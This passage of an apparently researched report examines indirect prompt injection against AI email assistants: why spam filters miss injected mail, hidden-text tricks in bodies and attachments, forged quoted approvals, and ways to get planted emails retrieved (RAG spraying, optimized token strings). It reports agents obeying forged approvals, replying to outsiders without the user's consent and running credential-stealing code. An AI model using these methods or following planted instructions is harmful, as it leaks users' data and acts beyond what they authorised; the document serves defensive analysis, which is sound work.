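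Many of the attacks in earlier sections didn't need a false identity. Aim's email to Copilot and the hidden text in the false Gmail warning worked because of their content and didn't rely on the recipient recognizing the sender.

### What a filter can find in a plain message

Spam and phishing filters start from the sender's identity and add other evidence. One important input is reputation, the record of earlier mail from the same source. Kitterman argues that reputation is likely to be more accurate for domains than for IP addresses, because domains change less often. A DMARC pass lets the receiver attribute a stream of mail to a domain and judge the domain by that mail. A stranger's new domain has little or no history, which may look suspicious, but a webmail account shares a domain with millions of ordinary users. An attacker can also exploit a domain that already has a good reputation,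 as in the Barracuda case, where the public-sector domain helped the message get through.

Filters also look at volume. The loan advertising campaign that Microsoft found sent more than two million messages on its busiest day, which gave Microsoft's filter many messages to compare. But an attacker who wants one company's data may need to send only one email.

Mail filters can inspect links and attachments directly. Microsoft (2026) describes two checks in Defender for Office 365, its mail-security product. Safe Links scans web addresses and opens suspicious ones in a test environment while the mail is in transit, then checks them again when a user clicks. If the customer has set up a policy for it, Safe Attachments opens files in a virtual machine before delivery and looks for malicious behaviour.

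Such checks had nothing to inspect in the false Gmail warning. An email that steals data usually has to contain an address to send the data to, which a filter can examine. But the server at that address doesn't have to host a fake login page or malware, and could look like an empty website to a scanner. The second check, made when the user clicks a link, may not happen either. In ShadowLeak, the agent opened the address from OpenAI's own servers, so the user never clicked anything.

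Filters also check an email's wording for claims common in phishing, such as that a password is about to expire, an account needs confirming, or a payment is overdue. Text written for a model can be on any subject and ask for something no phishing email asks for, such as moving an item from one document into another. It can also read like ordinary office mail, as Aim's did.

### Four public classifiers and 120 attack emails

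Wu and colleagues tested the wording question directly. Their attack emails imitate faults in the mail system, such as a full mailbox or a failed delivery, and present the attacker's request as the repair. They ran the 120 emails generated for their main experiment, five for each combination of four attack goals and six language models, through four classifiers. These were the most-downloaded classifiers that accept email text on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

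| Classifier | Emails flagged, out of 120 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| cybersectony (phishing) | 9 | 7.50% | 4.00% to 13.64% |
| ealvaradob (phishing) | 8 | 6.67% | 3.42% to 12.61% |
| h-e-l-l-o (spam) | 6 | 5.00% | 2.31% to 10.48% |
| mrm8488 (spam) | 11 | 9.17% | 5.20% to 15.67% |

Together, the four classifiers would have caught at most 34 of the 120 emails (28%), even if no two had flagged the same one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers look for textual patterns, such as requests for login details and suspicious addresses, that emails written for an agent may not contain.

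The tested classifiers were downloadable models, not the filters Gmail or Outlook use. The result matters for a developer who adds a free classifier to a home-made email agent, since the test covers roughly that protection. But the classifiers judged only text, without the information a large provider has about the sender, the sending server and how many similar messages had gone out. The results also provide little evidence about Microsoft's XPIA classifier or others trained specifically on injections.

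The main results include no comparable figures for ordinary phishing, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier that catches 7% of these emails has a specific blind spot or is poor at catching phishing in general. One model also generated all 120 emails from the same recipe, so they resemble each other more than emails from different attackers would. The confidence intervals don't account for this similarity.

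### What Google and Microsoft screen for

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* reports that Gmail automatically blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Nearly all of that is mass-produced mail, which filters handle best. The figure doesn't show how well Gmail stops injections, because if they made up less than one in a thousand of those messages, Gmail could miss every one, catch everything else, and still block more than 99.9%.

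Google checks separately for malicious instructions when a user asks Gemini about their mail or files. Classifiers trained on real examples look for these instructions and remove the material containing them before the model answers. Unlike a filter that runs only at delivery, this check can catch an old email using a classifier that Google trained after the email arrived.

Microsoft Defender now also checks inbound email for prompt injections. Microsoft told administrators in July that the new protection targets content that tries to manipulate assistants and agents, with attacks "designed to exfiltrate information, discover tools, or expose system prompts". A false password warning and an instruction to delete mail don't fit any of those three aims, although the list may not be complete. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that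 the protection runs alongside the existing checks for spam and business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier. Customers with the right licence don't have to configure anything.

Microsoft automatically quarantines only the threats it identifies with high confidence. This caution makes sense because false alarms can far outnumber real attacks. If one email in a million is an injection and the detector wrongly flags one legitimate email in 10,000 (both figures are invented), even a detector that catches every injection quarantines about 100 legitimate messages for every injection. Some of those would presumably be security newsletters that quote an attack. A stricter threshold loses less legitimate mail but lets more disguised injections through, and an attacker who writes like a colleague is trying to stay below that threshold.

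A search found no published test of Gmail's or Outlook's own filters against injected email, although both companies presumably run such tests. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' attacks on working email agents. They tried 492 combinations of agent and mail service, covering ten services including Gmail and Outlook, and hijacked the agent in every combination, in 931 total attempts. Each hijack required an email that the agent could read, so if each attempt was one email, at least 492 of the 931 (53%) got past whatever filtering the services applied. For Gmail alone, at least 63 of 121 (52%) did.

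The real delivery rate could be far higher, because some failures must have come from models that ignored the message. However, the researchers wrote to their own test mailboxes, and sending a few emails to an account the sender already writes to isn't much like sending a cold email to a company. Some agents may also be able to read the spam folder. Still, the figures show that, under those conditions, filters did not stop most of these emails before an agent could read them.

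Google doesn't claim that filtering will solve indirect prompt injection, which it described in a later post as not the kind of technical problem that can be solved once and for all.

### Limiting the assistant to trusted senders

If a filter can't recognize a malicious email by its content, the assistant could treat mail differently depending on who sent it. Authentication makes such a rule enforceable, because without it anyone could write a contact's address in the From field.

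The strictest rule lets the assistant read only mail from the user's contacts. This cuts an ordinary stranger's chance of selection, the second factor in the formula, to zero. But it also excludes the mail that people most often need help with. The plumber in Google's mailbox-search example, who quoted once, may well not be in anyone's contacts. The assistant would be close to useless for an accounts clerk who hears from new suppliers, a recruiter who hears from applicants, or a support desk that hears almost entirely from people it has never met.

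Excluding outside mail from the assistant's search is a milder restriction. The assistant could still summarize a stranger's email that the user opens and asks about, but a search on an unrelated question couldn't retrieve it alongside confidential documents, which is how EchoLeak worked. The user would lose every search answer that depends on a customer's or supplier's message, often without knowing it, because the results look the same whether the search skipped a message or found nothing.

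The third option is to label outside mail as untrusted and let the model read it. This loses no mail, but it depends on the model to act on the label. The label is more useful if ordinary software enforces it, for example by blocking tool calls whenever a stranger's message is in the model's input.

Few products seem to support these rules. The closest matches are the options for excluding external email that Microsoft reportedly added to Copilot after EchoLeak, and the trigger conditions in Copilot Studio, which a builder could presumably base on the sender's address. Gmail's AI Inbox uses contacts to identify who matters to the user, but not to determine whose mail is safe to read. A search found no documentation of a mainstream assistant that reads only mail from known contacts, and no measurement of how much useful mail such a rule would exclude.

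A rule that checks the sender has to compare the full address, since senders can put anything in the display name, and require a DMARC pass. Kitterman recommends that receiving servers record the SPF result in the message header, where later software can use it. A sender can also write a false result into the header, so the assistant's software should accept only the result its own provider added, and shouldn't leave that decision to the model.

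The rule also needs a sensible definition of a contact. If contacts include everyone the user has ever written to, a stranger can send a harmless question, wait for a reply, and put the injection in the second email. A poorly written rule might count the user's out-of-office message as a reply.

A compromised colleague defeats all of these rules. Mail from the colleague's real account comes from the right servers with a valid signature, and the address is already on the list. The phishing campaign that Scholten and Filar described used hijacked business accounts, so attackers already have a supply of them. Suppose a user trusts 200 people, each with a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, independently of the others (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one of them does is

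$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

With 20 trusted people, the chance that at least one account is stolen is about 18%. Most thieves would not use the account to attack this particular user's assistant, so the chance of an actual attack is much lower. A short list is still safer, and a rule that trusts everyone in a large company amounts to a long one.

Email agents could make this worse by giving attackers access to trusted accounts without a stolen password. In one attack scenario from Wu and colleagues, the hijacked agent searches the victim's mail for frequent correspondents and then writes to them from the victim's account. If those correspondents use agents that trust mail from known contacts, the attacker can exploit that trust through the first victim's agent.

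Trusted systems can also relay text written by strangers. When a visitor fills in the contact form on a company's website, the notification may reach staff from an internal address, with the visitor's text in the body. A rule that trusts internal senders would let it through.

Sender trust is still useful for some assistants because it narrows the possible attackers from anyone with an internet connection to people who can get into, or write through, a trusted account. It helps most with an agent that runs unattended on every incoming email. If an agent processes invoices from 40 registered suppliers, restricting it to their addresses blocks very little of the mail it needs. The same restriction on a clerk's general assistant would block much of the mail it needs to read.

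## Instructions carried in attachments and forwarded threads

An email from a trusted sender may include a file that someone else wrote or a copy of a stranger's earlier message, and the sender's own text may have parts the recipient never sees. A rule about trusted senders treats the whole email as the work of one person. The carrier, the part of the message that holds the injected text, affects whether the text reaches the model and whether anyone notices it.

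### Text in the body that the reader can't see

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Barracuda often sees four ways of hiding instructions: HTML comments, text made invisible with CSS (the code that styles a web page or email), Base64 encoding and zero-width characters. HTML comments are notes in the code that mail programs don't display. Base64 turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols that looks like nonsense to people but that many language models can decode. Zero-width characters take up no room on the screen.

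CSS offers the most ways to hide text. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes phishing emails whose senders pushed text thousands of pixels past the left edge of the screen and hid the scrollbar that might have revealed it. The senders were trying to confuse spam filters, but the same trick would hide instructions to an assistant from the recipient.

How much of this reaches the model depends on how the software prepares the message. Raw HTML contains everything. Many developers convert the HTML to plain text first, which removes some hidden text by accident:

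| Technique | What the reader sees | After a simple conversion to plain text |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Nothing | Usually gone |
| Text hidden with CSS | Nothing, or blank space | Still there, and now looks like any other text |
| Zero-width or other invisible characters | Nothing | Still there unless the software strips them |
| Base64 | A meaningless string, unless CSS hides that too | Still there, but the model has to decode it |

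The conversion can make CSS hiding worse, because it throws away the styling that would have shown that the text was invisible.

Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before a filter searches for suspicious words and before an AI assistant reads the message. Its mail filter can also take a picture of an email and extract the text from the picture. An assistant given only that text would receive roughly what the recipient sees, which would counter all four techniques. Microsoft describes this as a method for filtering mail and doesn't say that Copilot uses it.

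Invisible characters can also hide the data an assistant sends out. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a security researcher's account of a flaw reported in early 2024, describes an email that told Copilot to search the mailbox for other messages, including one with a Slack login code. Copilot then wrote the stolen text into a link using invisible characters. The link looked harmless, but the victim still had to click it. The exploits had stopped working by the time the account was published in August 2024.

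Attackers don't always need to hide their text. Aim's email to Copilot used ordinary wording and addressed the recipient. Hiding text helps most when the user clicks a summary button, because they have the message open and might notice a strange paragraph. When the assistant searches the mailbox instead, the user may never open the email.

### When an assistant opens an attachment

Microsoft's *Summarize email attachments with Copilot* (2025) announced that Copilot in Outlook would summarize attached PDF, Word and PowerPoint files from mid-May 2025, but users had to request the attachment summary separately. An injection in an attachment therefore required one more action from the victim than an injection in the email body.

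That extra step is disappearing. Microsoft's *Email attachment summarization (Classic Attachments)* (2025) lists a feature, marked as launched by September 2025, that lets users ask Copilot Chat about an email's body and attachments together. The feature also adds support for Excel, plain text, JSON and XML files. Microsoft's *Summarize email with Copilot chat* (2025) describes a button that summarizes an email and its attachments in one click. In April 2026 Microsoft paused the button's rollout on the web, Mac and desktop but continued it on phones.

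An attachment could also reach the model through an index, a searchable store that software builds in advance. Microsoft says that Copilot's index covers the user's mailbox, along with Word, PowerPoint, PDF and some other files, and that administrators can't disable it. The documentation doesn't specify whether "mailbox" includes attachments. Asked about this in an online discussion, a Microsoft employee replied that the index supported only text-based files of the listed types, so it would skip a ZIP archive (Microsoft, 2024). This implies that Copilot does index attached PDFs, but the reply is informal and nearly three years old. If it is right, a question on a related subject could bring up a stranger's PDF that nobody has opened.

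Copilot does not summarize encrypted attachments, which may explain why the campaign Barracuda found did not rely on its password-protected attachment to carry instructions for the assistant.

### How software gets text out of a file

A PDF stores instructions for drawing characters at particular positions on a page. Extraction software collects the characters and works out their order, often without checking their colour or whether a picture covers them. Many legitimate PDFs contain invisible text, since scanning programs commonly put a transparent copy of the recognized words over the image of each page so that people can search the document. An extractor that discarded all invisible text would lose the contents of many legitimate scans.

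Modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of XML files, which keep the text apart from most of its formatting. An extractor that takes only the text therefore returns white lettering on a white page the same way it returns black lettering. The archive can also hold comments, speaker notes and hidden worksheets, and whether they reach the model depends on the extractor. Microsoft's documentation of the index lists the supported file types but not which parts of each file the index includes.

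An image file has no characters to extract, so the software either runs optical character recognition, which turns pictures of words into text, or passes the image to a model that accepts images. An attacker can still make the words too faint or too small for a person to notice. Zenity's coffee invitation carried some of its instructions in an image.

A security scanner that opens an attachment and watches for malicious behaviour will find little in these cases, because the injected instructions don't do anything when the scanner opens the document.

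### Disclosed attacks through files

Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports the closest thing to an attachment attack, which researcher Adam Logue published in 2025. He hid instructions in white text across several sheets of an Excel file. When a user asked Copilot to summarize the file, Copilot followed the hidden instructions instead and leaked data such as recent emails through a diagram it drew. The security company Rewterz advises disabling links in AI-generated diagrams.

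The published account starts with the user asking for a summary and doesn't establish how the file arrived. The other file-based attacks have the same limitation for a study of email:

| Assistant | The malicious file | How it reached the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Excel file with white text (Cyber Security News) | Not shown |
| Copilot | Word document that made Copilot pose as a scammer (Embrace The Red) | OneDrive |
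| ChatGPT | File that planted rules in memory (Radware) | The user shared it with ChatGPT |
| Gemini | Document that changed the summary of another document (Martin and Yeung) | Google Drive |

A search found no disclosed case in which someone demonstrated an attack on Copilot, Gemini or ChatGPT through a malicious PDF or Office file attached to an email. Figueroa claims that the hidden text in the false Gmail warning would also work in Google's Docs, Slides and Drive search, but doesn't demonstrate it.

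An attacker could easily have attached Logue's spreadsheet to an email, and Copilot Chat could read Excel attachments by then, so this route is plausible. Researchers may have had little reason to try it, since an injection in the email body reaches the model in fewer steps.

### A stranger's words in a colleague's email

Suppose a stranger emails a company's purchasing manager asking about a delivery. Near the end, the message asks whoever looks after the account to send a list of unpaid invoices to a new address. The manager reads the first two lines and forwards the email to an accounts clerk, adding "Can you handle this?" Her mail program includes the stranger's text below hers.

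When a manager forwards a stranger's email to a clerk, the clerk receives a new message with the manager's address in the From field. The company's server sent and signed it, so SPF, DKIM and DMARC all pass for the company's domain. If the clerk's assistant trusts internal mail, it will also trust the paragraph the stranger wrote.

The DKIM signature can't separate the two authors. If $c$ is the manager's text and $s$ is the stranger's, the company's server signs a hash of the joined text:

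$$h(c \,\|\, s)$$

Changing a letter in either part would break the signature, but the hash doesn't record where $c$ ends and $s$ begins, or that two people wrote them. Mail programs mark quoted text with a line, an indent or a block giving the earlier sender and date, but these marks are part of the body, so anyone can type them.

Ignoring quoted text would be safe but useless here, because the task the manager wants done is in the quotation.

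Replies also copy the stranger's text, so if each of $n$ replies quotes everything before it, the thread contains $n+1$ copies of the original message. If someone deletes the original, or a filter later recognizes and quarantines it, $n$ copies remain in mail from colleagues. Copilot's thread summary covers the whole conversation, although Copilot may remove repeated quotations first.

Gmail and Outlook paste the original message's text into a forwarded email by default. Forwarding the original as an attached email would keep more evidence of where it came from, because the attached message retains its own header. If that header includes a DKIM signature that still verifies, software could establish which domain the original came from.

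### What ARC adds when a server forwards the mail

Automatic forwarding causes a different problem, because it can make legitimate messages fail DMARC. When a mailing list or a forwarding rule passes on a message, the author's address usually stays in the From field, but a new server delivers it. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) explains that SPF then fails by design, because the author's domain doesn't list the forwarder's server. DKIM survives only if the forwarder leaves the signed parts alone, and many forwarders add a footer, tag the subject line or change the encoding. If both SPF and DKIM fail, so does DMARC.

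The IETF's RFC 8617, *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (2019), defined ARC, an experimental protocol meant to preserve email authentication results through forwarding. Each participating forwarder records the results of its authentication checks on the message it received, then signs that record. The final receiver can verify the chain of signatures and see, for example, that DKIM passed before a mailing list added its footer.

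Adams and Levine state that ARC "does not assert message authorship". An ARC chain shows that a forwarder altered the message but not what it altered, so a receiver can't tell a footer from a new paragraph of instructions. The receiver also has to decide which forwarders to trust. Even early adopters resorted to lists of approved forwarders, and nobody built a reputation system that worked across the internet.

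In an April 2026 working draft that expires on 24 October 2026, Adams and Levine propose retiring ARC in favour of ideas now going into DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM. DKIM2 would sign the source and destination of each message, but these details would still describe the message as a whole.

ARC doesn't help in the clerk's case, because the manager's email is a new message that already passes every check. SPF, DKIM and ARC all apply to the message as a whole, so none of them identifies who wrote each part. The mail program that pastes the quotation would have to label each author's text, and the receiving assistant would need a reason to trust those labels.

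### Experiments on quoted threads

A search found only one paper that directly tests quoted threads. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports two relevant experiments.

In one test, the user asked an email assistant for something that didn't involve sending mail, such as a summary. Another language model wrote attack emails meant to make the assistant send a message anyway. The attacking model could revise each email up to 15 times in each of three separate runs, with feedback after every attempt. Most often, it invented an earlier message from the user, quoted further down the thread, in which the user appeared to have already approved the action.

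The attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrefined emails that the researchers started from. The first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. When the researchers reused the best emails unchanged on other models, the success rates were 63.3% for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The jump from under 1% to nearly 97% can't be attributed to the forged quotation alone, because the attacker was also refining its wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had told the attacker to prefer forged quotations, so its choice doesn't show that they were the most effective trick available. They also print two responses from the same Claude model. In the starting email, the sender claimed that someone had cleared the assistant to reply, and Claude flagged the email as a prompt injection. When the claim appeared in a forged reply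 from the user, Claude described it as something the user had "explicitly stated".

The attacker also had advantages that a stranger normally lacks. It could read the assistant's system prompt, which instructed the assistant to send mail without asking whenever that seemed appropriate.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a short proof of why forged approvals are hard to resist. Suppose the assistant sees exactly the same thing whether the user really wrote the quoted approval or an attacker invented it. Let $p$ be the chance that it acts. It wrongly obeys the forgery with probability $p$ and wrongly ignores the real approval with probability $1-p$, so

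$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

and at least one of the two error rates is 50% or higher. The proof holds only if the assistant has no way to tell the cases apart, as the authors acknowledge. A real mail assistant often has one, since it could look for the quoted message in the user's sent folder. A missing message wouldn't prove forgery, because people delete mail, but it would be a good reason to ask. The assistant in the experiment had a single email to go on and no tool except one for sending.

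The second experiment, which has no attacker, is closer to the clerk's situation. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards an outsider's email and makes two requests. One is an internal task the user has delegated to the assistant, such as updating a tracker. The other is a reply to the outsider, which the user has not approved. In one example, the reply would accept a clause in a licensing contract.

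Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added one sentence saying that external communication needed their approval, Claude and GPT-5.4 never did so, and GPT-5.2 still did in 12%. Zero failures in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

In the paper's printed examples, the colleague explicitly suggests that the assistant answer the outsider, and the assistant mistakes the colleague's request for the user's permission. The purchasing manager made no such suggestion and hadn't read the paragraph about the invoices. Neither experiment tests a case like this, in which a genuine colleague passes on hostile text without noticing it.

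## Getting an attacker's email retrieved

Instructions in a message body, an attachment or a quoted thread have no effect until the assistant's software passes them to the model. The chance of that, $P(S \mid D)$ in the formula for a successful attack, depends mostly on how the software chooses which mail to read.

### Newest mail, matching words or similar meaning

The simplest retrieval rule is to take the newest messages. An assistant that summarizes recent mail can fetch the last ten regardless of their content.

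Keyword search looks for documents that contain words from the question. A common scoring formula, BM25, gives higher scores to documents that contain the question's rarer words and adjusts for document length. Keyword search works well for finding an invoice number, but if the user asks about an "estimate", it may miss an email in which the plumber wrote "quote".

Embedding search compares meanings rather than keywords. Hybrid search combines the two, and some systems add a reranker, another model that reorders the top results before the answering model receives them. An email agent may also write its own search queries, which may not contain any of the user's words.

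### How embedding search ranks mail

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, often 768 or more, called an embedding. Training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the usual measure of similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

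The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

Embedding models accept a limited amount of text at a time, so software usually cuts long emails into passages and stores an embedding for each. When the user asks a question $q$, the software computes its embedding $E(q)$, scores the stored passages against it, and gives the model the $k$ highest. This is top-*k* selection. If $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score among the genuine passages, the attacker's passage $a$ gets in when

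$$\text{sim}(E(q), E(a)) > s_{(k)}$$

Suppose the clerk asks about a supplier's payment terms. The three best genuine passages score 0.82, 0.78 and 0.75, and the attacker's passage scores 0.79 (all four values are invented). With $k = 3$, the attacker's passage only has to beat 0.75, so the model receives it along with the genuine passages scoring 0.82 and 0.78. With $k = 1$, it would have to beat 0.82 and would fail.

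An attacker with several matching passages can displace more of the genuine ones from the search results. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted documents in a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and used hybrid search to retrieve ten results per question. Before the attack, the results included relevant evidence for 66.3% of questions. One planted document lowered this to 64.7%, and five lowered it to 54.7%. Displacing genuine documents helps an attacker who wants to falsify an answer, but one who wants to steal data from the model's input, as in EchoLeak, needs those documents to be retrieved too.

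### RAG spraying

An outsider usually doesn't know what the user will ask. They could research the target and guess, but Ravia expects this to work poorly. A short email occupies a single point in the embedding space, and only questions close to that point will retrieve it.

Aim's alternative, which it called RAG spraying, spreads the same instructions over many points. An attacker can send many emails, or one very long email that the software will split into passages. The EchoLeak email was a long one that repeated the full instructions under each of its workplace headings. A question about parental leave would fall near the passage on leave, and a question about a new employee near the one on onboarding. The repetition matters because the software may retrieve only one passage, and that passage must contain the instructions for the attack to work.

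The team had considered a subtler version that replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, which should leave a text readable to a language model but move its embedding. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". An attacker could use such copies to cover the embedding space evenly, but would need the target's embedding model to know where each copy falls in it. Microsoft doesn't publish which model Copilot uses, so Aim used the headings instead. Ravia also notes that Copilot might not use a vector database (a store of embeddings), in which case the picture of points in a space is only an approximation.

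Spraying doesn't require knowledge of any particular question because the attacker needs only one hit. If a share $c$ of the user's questions would retrieve the email, the chance of at least one retrieval in $n$ questions is

$$1 - (1-c)^n$$

With $c = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, both invented, that is about 87%. The calculation treats the questions as independent, so it overstates the attacker's chances if the user keeps asking about the same project. A hit may also yield little unless the email can make the assistant fetch more, as in ReLeak. For example, a question about annual leave probably retrieves few documents worth stealing.

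### Requests that let in any new message

The attacker doesn't need spraying if the user asks for a summary of recent mail, one of the requests in Reddy and Gujral's threat model. An assistant that selects emails by date will read the attacker's email whatever it contains. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated mail assistant. In the easier levels, the attacker's email was always among the newest messages.

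If an assistant retrieves only the ten newest emails in a real mailbox, the attacker's email has to still be among them when the user makes a request. A clerk who receives 80 emails over an eight-hour day gets ten an hour, so each stays among the ten newest for about an hour. The attacker could send another copy every hour, but that would make the emails easier for a spam filter to detect. The attacker avoids this problem when the user asks about the whole day's mail or all unread mail. ShadowLeak relied on a request to go through the day's emails.

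Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, criticize experiments in which the user asks about the "latest email" and the attacker wrote it. They argue that such tests skip the hardest step, getting malicious text retrieved in response to a natural question. This is a good objection to tests that claim to cover document search, but it is weaker for mail, because what has just arrived is one of the most natural things to ask a mail assistant about, and some assistants summarize new mail without being asked.

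### Eleven collections and one planted document

Retrieval is a barrier for an attacker when the user asks about a topic. Chang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of 11 public collections that researchers use to test search systems. For each question they planted one document containing an injected instruction, and embedding search never returned it in the top five.

They then put a short string of words and word fragments, called tokens, in front of the instruction. If $D$ is the instruction and $x$ the string, the aim is to make

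$$f(x) = \text{sim}(E(q), E(x \,\|\, D))$$

as large as possible, where the double bar joins the two texts. The search program starts with 5,000 random strings, scores them with the embedding model, keeps the best fifth, and makes the tokens in those strings more likely in the next batch. After 30 rounds it has made 150,000 requests to the embedding model, which costs about $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's models. The table gives the share of questions for which the planted document reached the top five.

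| Collection | Documents | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 8.8 million | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 5.4 million | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 58,000 | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 26,000 | 24.0% | 78.2% | 100% |
| Average of all 11 | | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

(The text of the paper gives the last average as 95.6%.)

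The size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues list sizes from 26,000 documents upwards, but two of their collections appear to be about ten times smaller than listed. They give 36,000 and 52,000 documents, while Sung and colleagues count 3,633 and 5,183. If the smaller counts are right, the finding covers an even wider range of sizes.

The attack's success depended on competition from genuine documents, measured by the score of the fifth-best one, $s_{(k)}$ in the inequality above. In MS MARCO, that score averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when it failed.

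For a mailbox, this suggests that attackers do best with subjects the user has little mail about. If the clerk has one email about a new supplier and the software always returns five passages, the other four will be the next-best matches, however poor. Some software can require a minimum match score to prevent this, but the setting may not be on by default. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that a query mode in AnythingLLM, a program for asking questions about documents, had no minimum score unless the user set one, and returned passages even for meaningless input.

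### One Enron employee's mailbox

Chang and colleagues also attacked an email agent that could search one Enron employee's mailbox, send mail, list contacts and run code. They used a language model to write ten questions from that employee's history, such as how the company handled deals that brokers reported missing. The attacker planted one email for each question.

The optimized strings got the email into the top five for 98% to 100% of searches, even though the agent often reworded the question before searching. Copying the question into the email also achieved 100% for most kinds of attack, but only 56% to 63% for an email that tried to copy itself, because that email's instructions had little to do with the question. The next table shows results for the strongest version, which combined the optimized string with the question and had a retrieval rate of at least 98% in every row.

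| What the email tried to make the agent do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Send every contact a phishing link | 98% | 84% |
| Add a phishing link to an email the user requested | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the injected instructions into that email | 18% | 64% |
| Give a fixed false answer | 16% | 4% |
| Run a program that steals a login key, with one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same program, with several cooperating agents | 80% | 36% |

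These are end-to-end rates, and nearly all the variation comes from whether the model obeyed the email. GPT-4o almost never ran the program when working alone, but did so in 80% of trials when the work was split among agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code saw a request from a trusted teammate but not the email behind it.

The retrieval result is harder to apply to other mailboxes. The test used only one, which the paper describes as having more than 50 sent and received emails, without giving a total. The success of plain copying suggests that the other emails were weak matches for the questions. The attacker also knew each question in advance. Both models date from 2024, which affects the obedience rates but not retrieval. A search found no later study that repeated the test on other people's mail.

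Cohen and colleagues opened their worm with general text about a company. Chang and colleagues report that this method had a retrieval rate of effectively zero in their own set-up. The worm did better in its original tests, but if the assistant in those tests searched one employee's mail at a time, it gave the model up to 20 of only 100 emails. Retrieval is hardly a barrier when the model receives that large a share of the mailbox.

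### How much the attacker has to know

The exact wording of a question does not matter much. Chang and colleagues reworded the questions after optimizing their strings, and in most collections retrieval fell by less than ten percentage points. Sung and colleagues tested how many of a question's words an attacker needs, using 162 long scientific claims as search queries. Two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the useful ones, put a planted document in the top ten 39.5% of the time, and four words did so 89.5% of the time. The researchers planted five documents per query, so a single email would probably do worse. But an outsider who knows that a clerk handles invoices for a particular supplier can guess a few words of a likely question.

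Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, assumed the attacker knows the question and built four kinds of page with simple methods and no optimization. They tested the pages on the same scientific abstracts, and the pages reached the top ten in 84.5% to 94.1% of cases, depending on the search method. One kind put the question's words in hidden fields that the search software indexed, and it reached the top ten at least 96% of the time. An HTML email can hide words in much the same way if the software indexes its invisible text.

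These pages did little once retrieved. Zhou and colleagues passed 104 of them to two small language models and confirmed no case in which a model carried out the injected task. Four cases in each test condition remained unresolved, and the researchers chose the final test of success after seeing preliminary results, so this isn't good evidence that the attacks were harmless. It does show why a retrieval rate can't stand in for a success rate. (Three of the researchers worked on both this study and the one by Sung and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.)

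An attacker who uses optimized strings also needs to build them for the right embedding model. Chang and colleagues built strings for one model and tried them on others. Strings made with a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, while those made with OpenAI's averaged 74% across the models tested. With OpenAI's model, a string that worked 80% of the time at the start of the text almost never worked at position 20. A mail assistant that puts the sender's name and the date ahead of the body before computing the embedding could accidentally have the same effect.

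An attacker may be able to find out which embedding model an assistant uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes how someone who can ask a system questions and see the passages it returns can tell candidate models apart. The attacker can't do this with the victim's assistant, but could with their own account on the same product, if it shows enough of what it retrieved.

Hybrid search makes the optimized strings less useful, because they can match a question's embedding without sharing its words. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 security posts. Each attack needed two planted documents to appear together in the top five, which happened in 38% of attacks with embeddings alone and in none with hybrid search. When Thornton optimized the documents for both methods and used a smaller sample, the rate was 20% to 44%. Hybrid search is much less effective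 against documents that simply copy the question. In tests by Sung and colleagues, one document that repeated the whole question reached the hybrid top ten every time in one collection and 89% of the time in the other.

A reranker can help an attacker or a defender. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added injections to product listings that had ranked tenth for a shopping query. About a fifth of the edited listings dropped out of the search results because the added text diluted their match with the query. For a blunt instruction to ignore everything else, about two fifths dropped out. When the researchers kept the edited listing in the results and had a language model rerank them, the more effective attacks moved it from tenth place to about third or fourth on average. A reranker built on a language model processes the injected text and may follow it. The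 researchers deliberately used a model known to be vulnerable, so other rerankers may resist better.

### The ranking rules of commercial assistants

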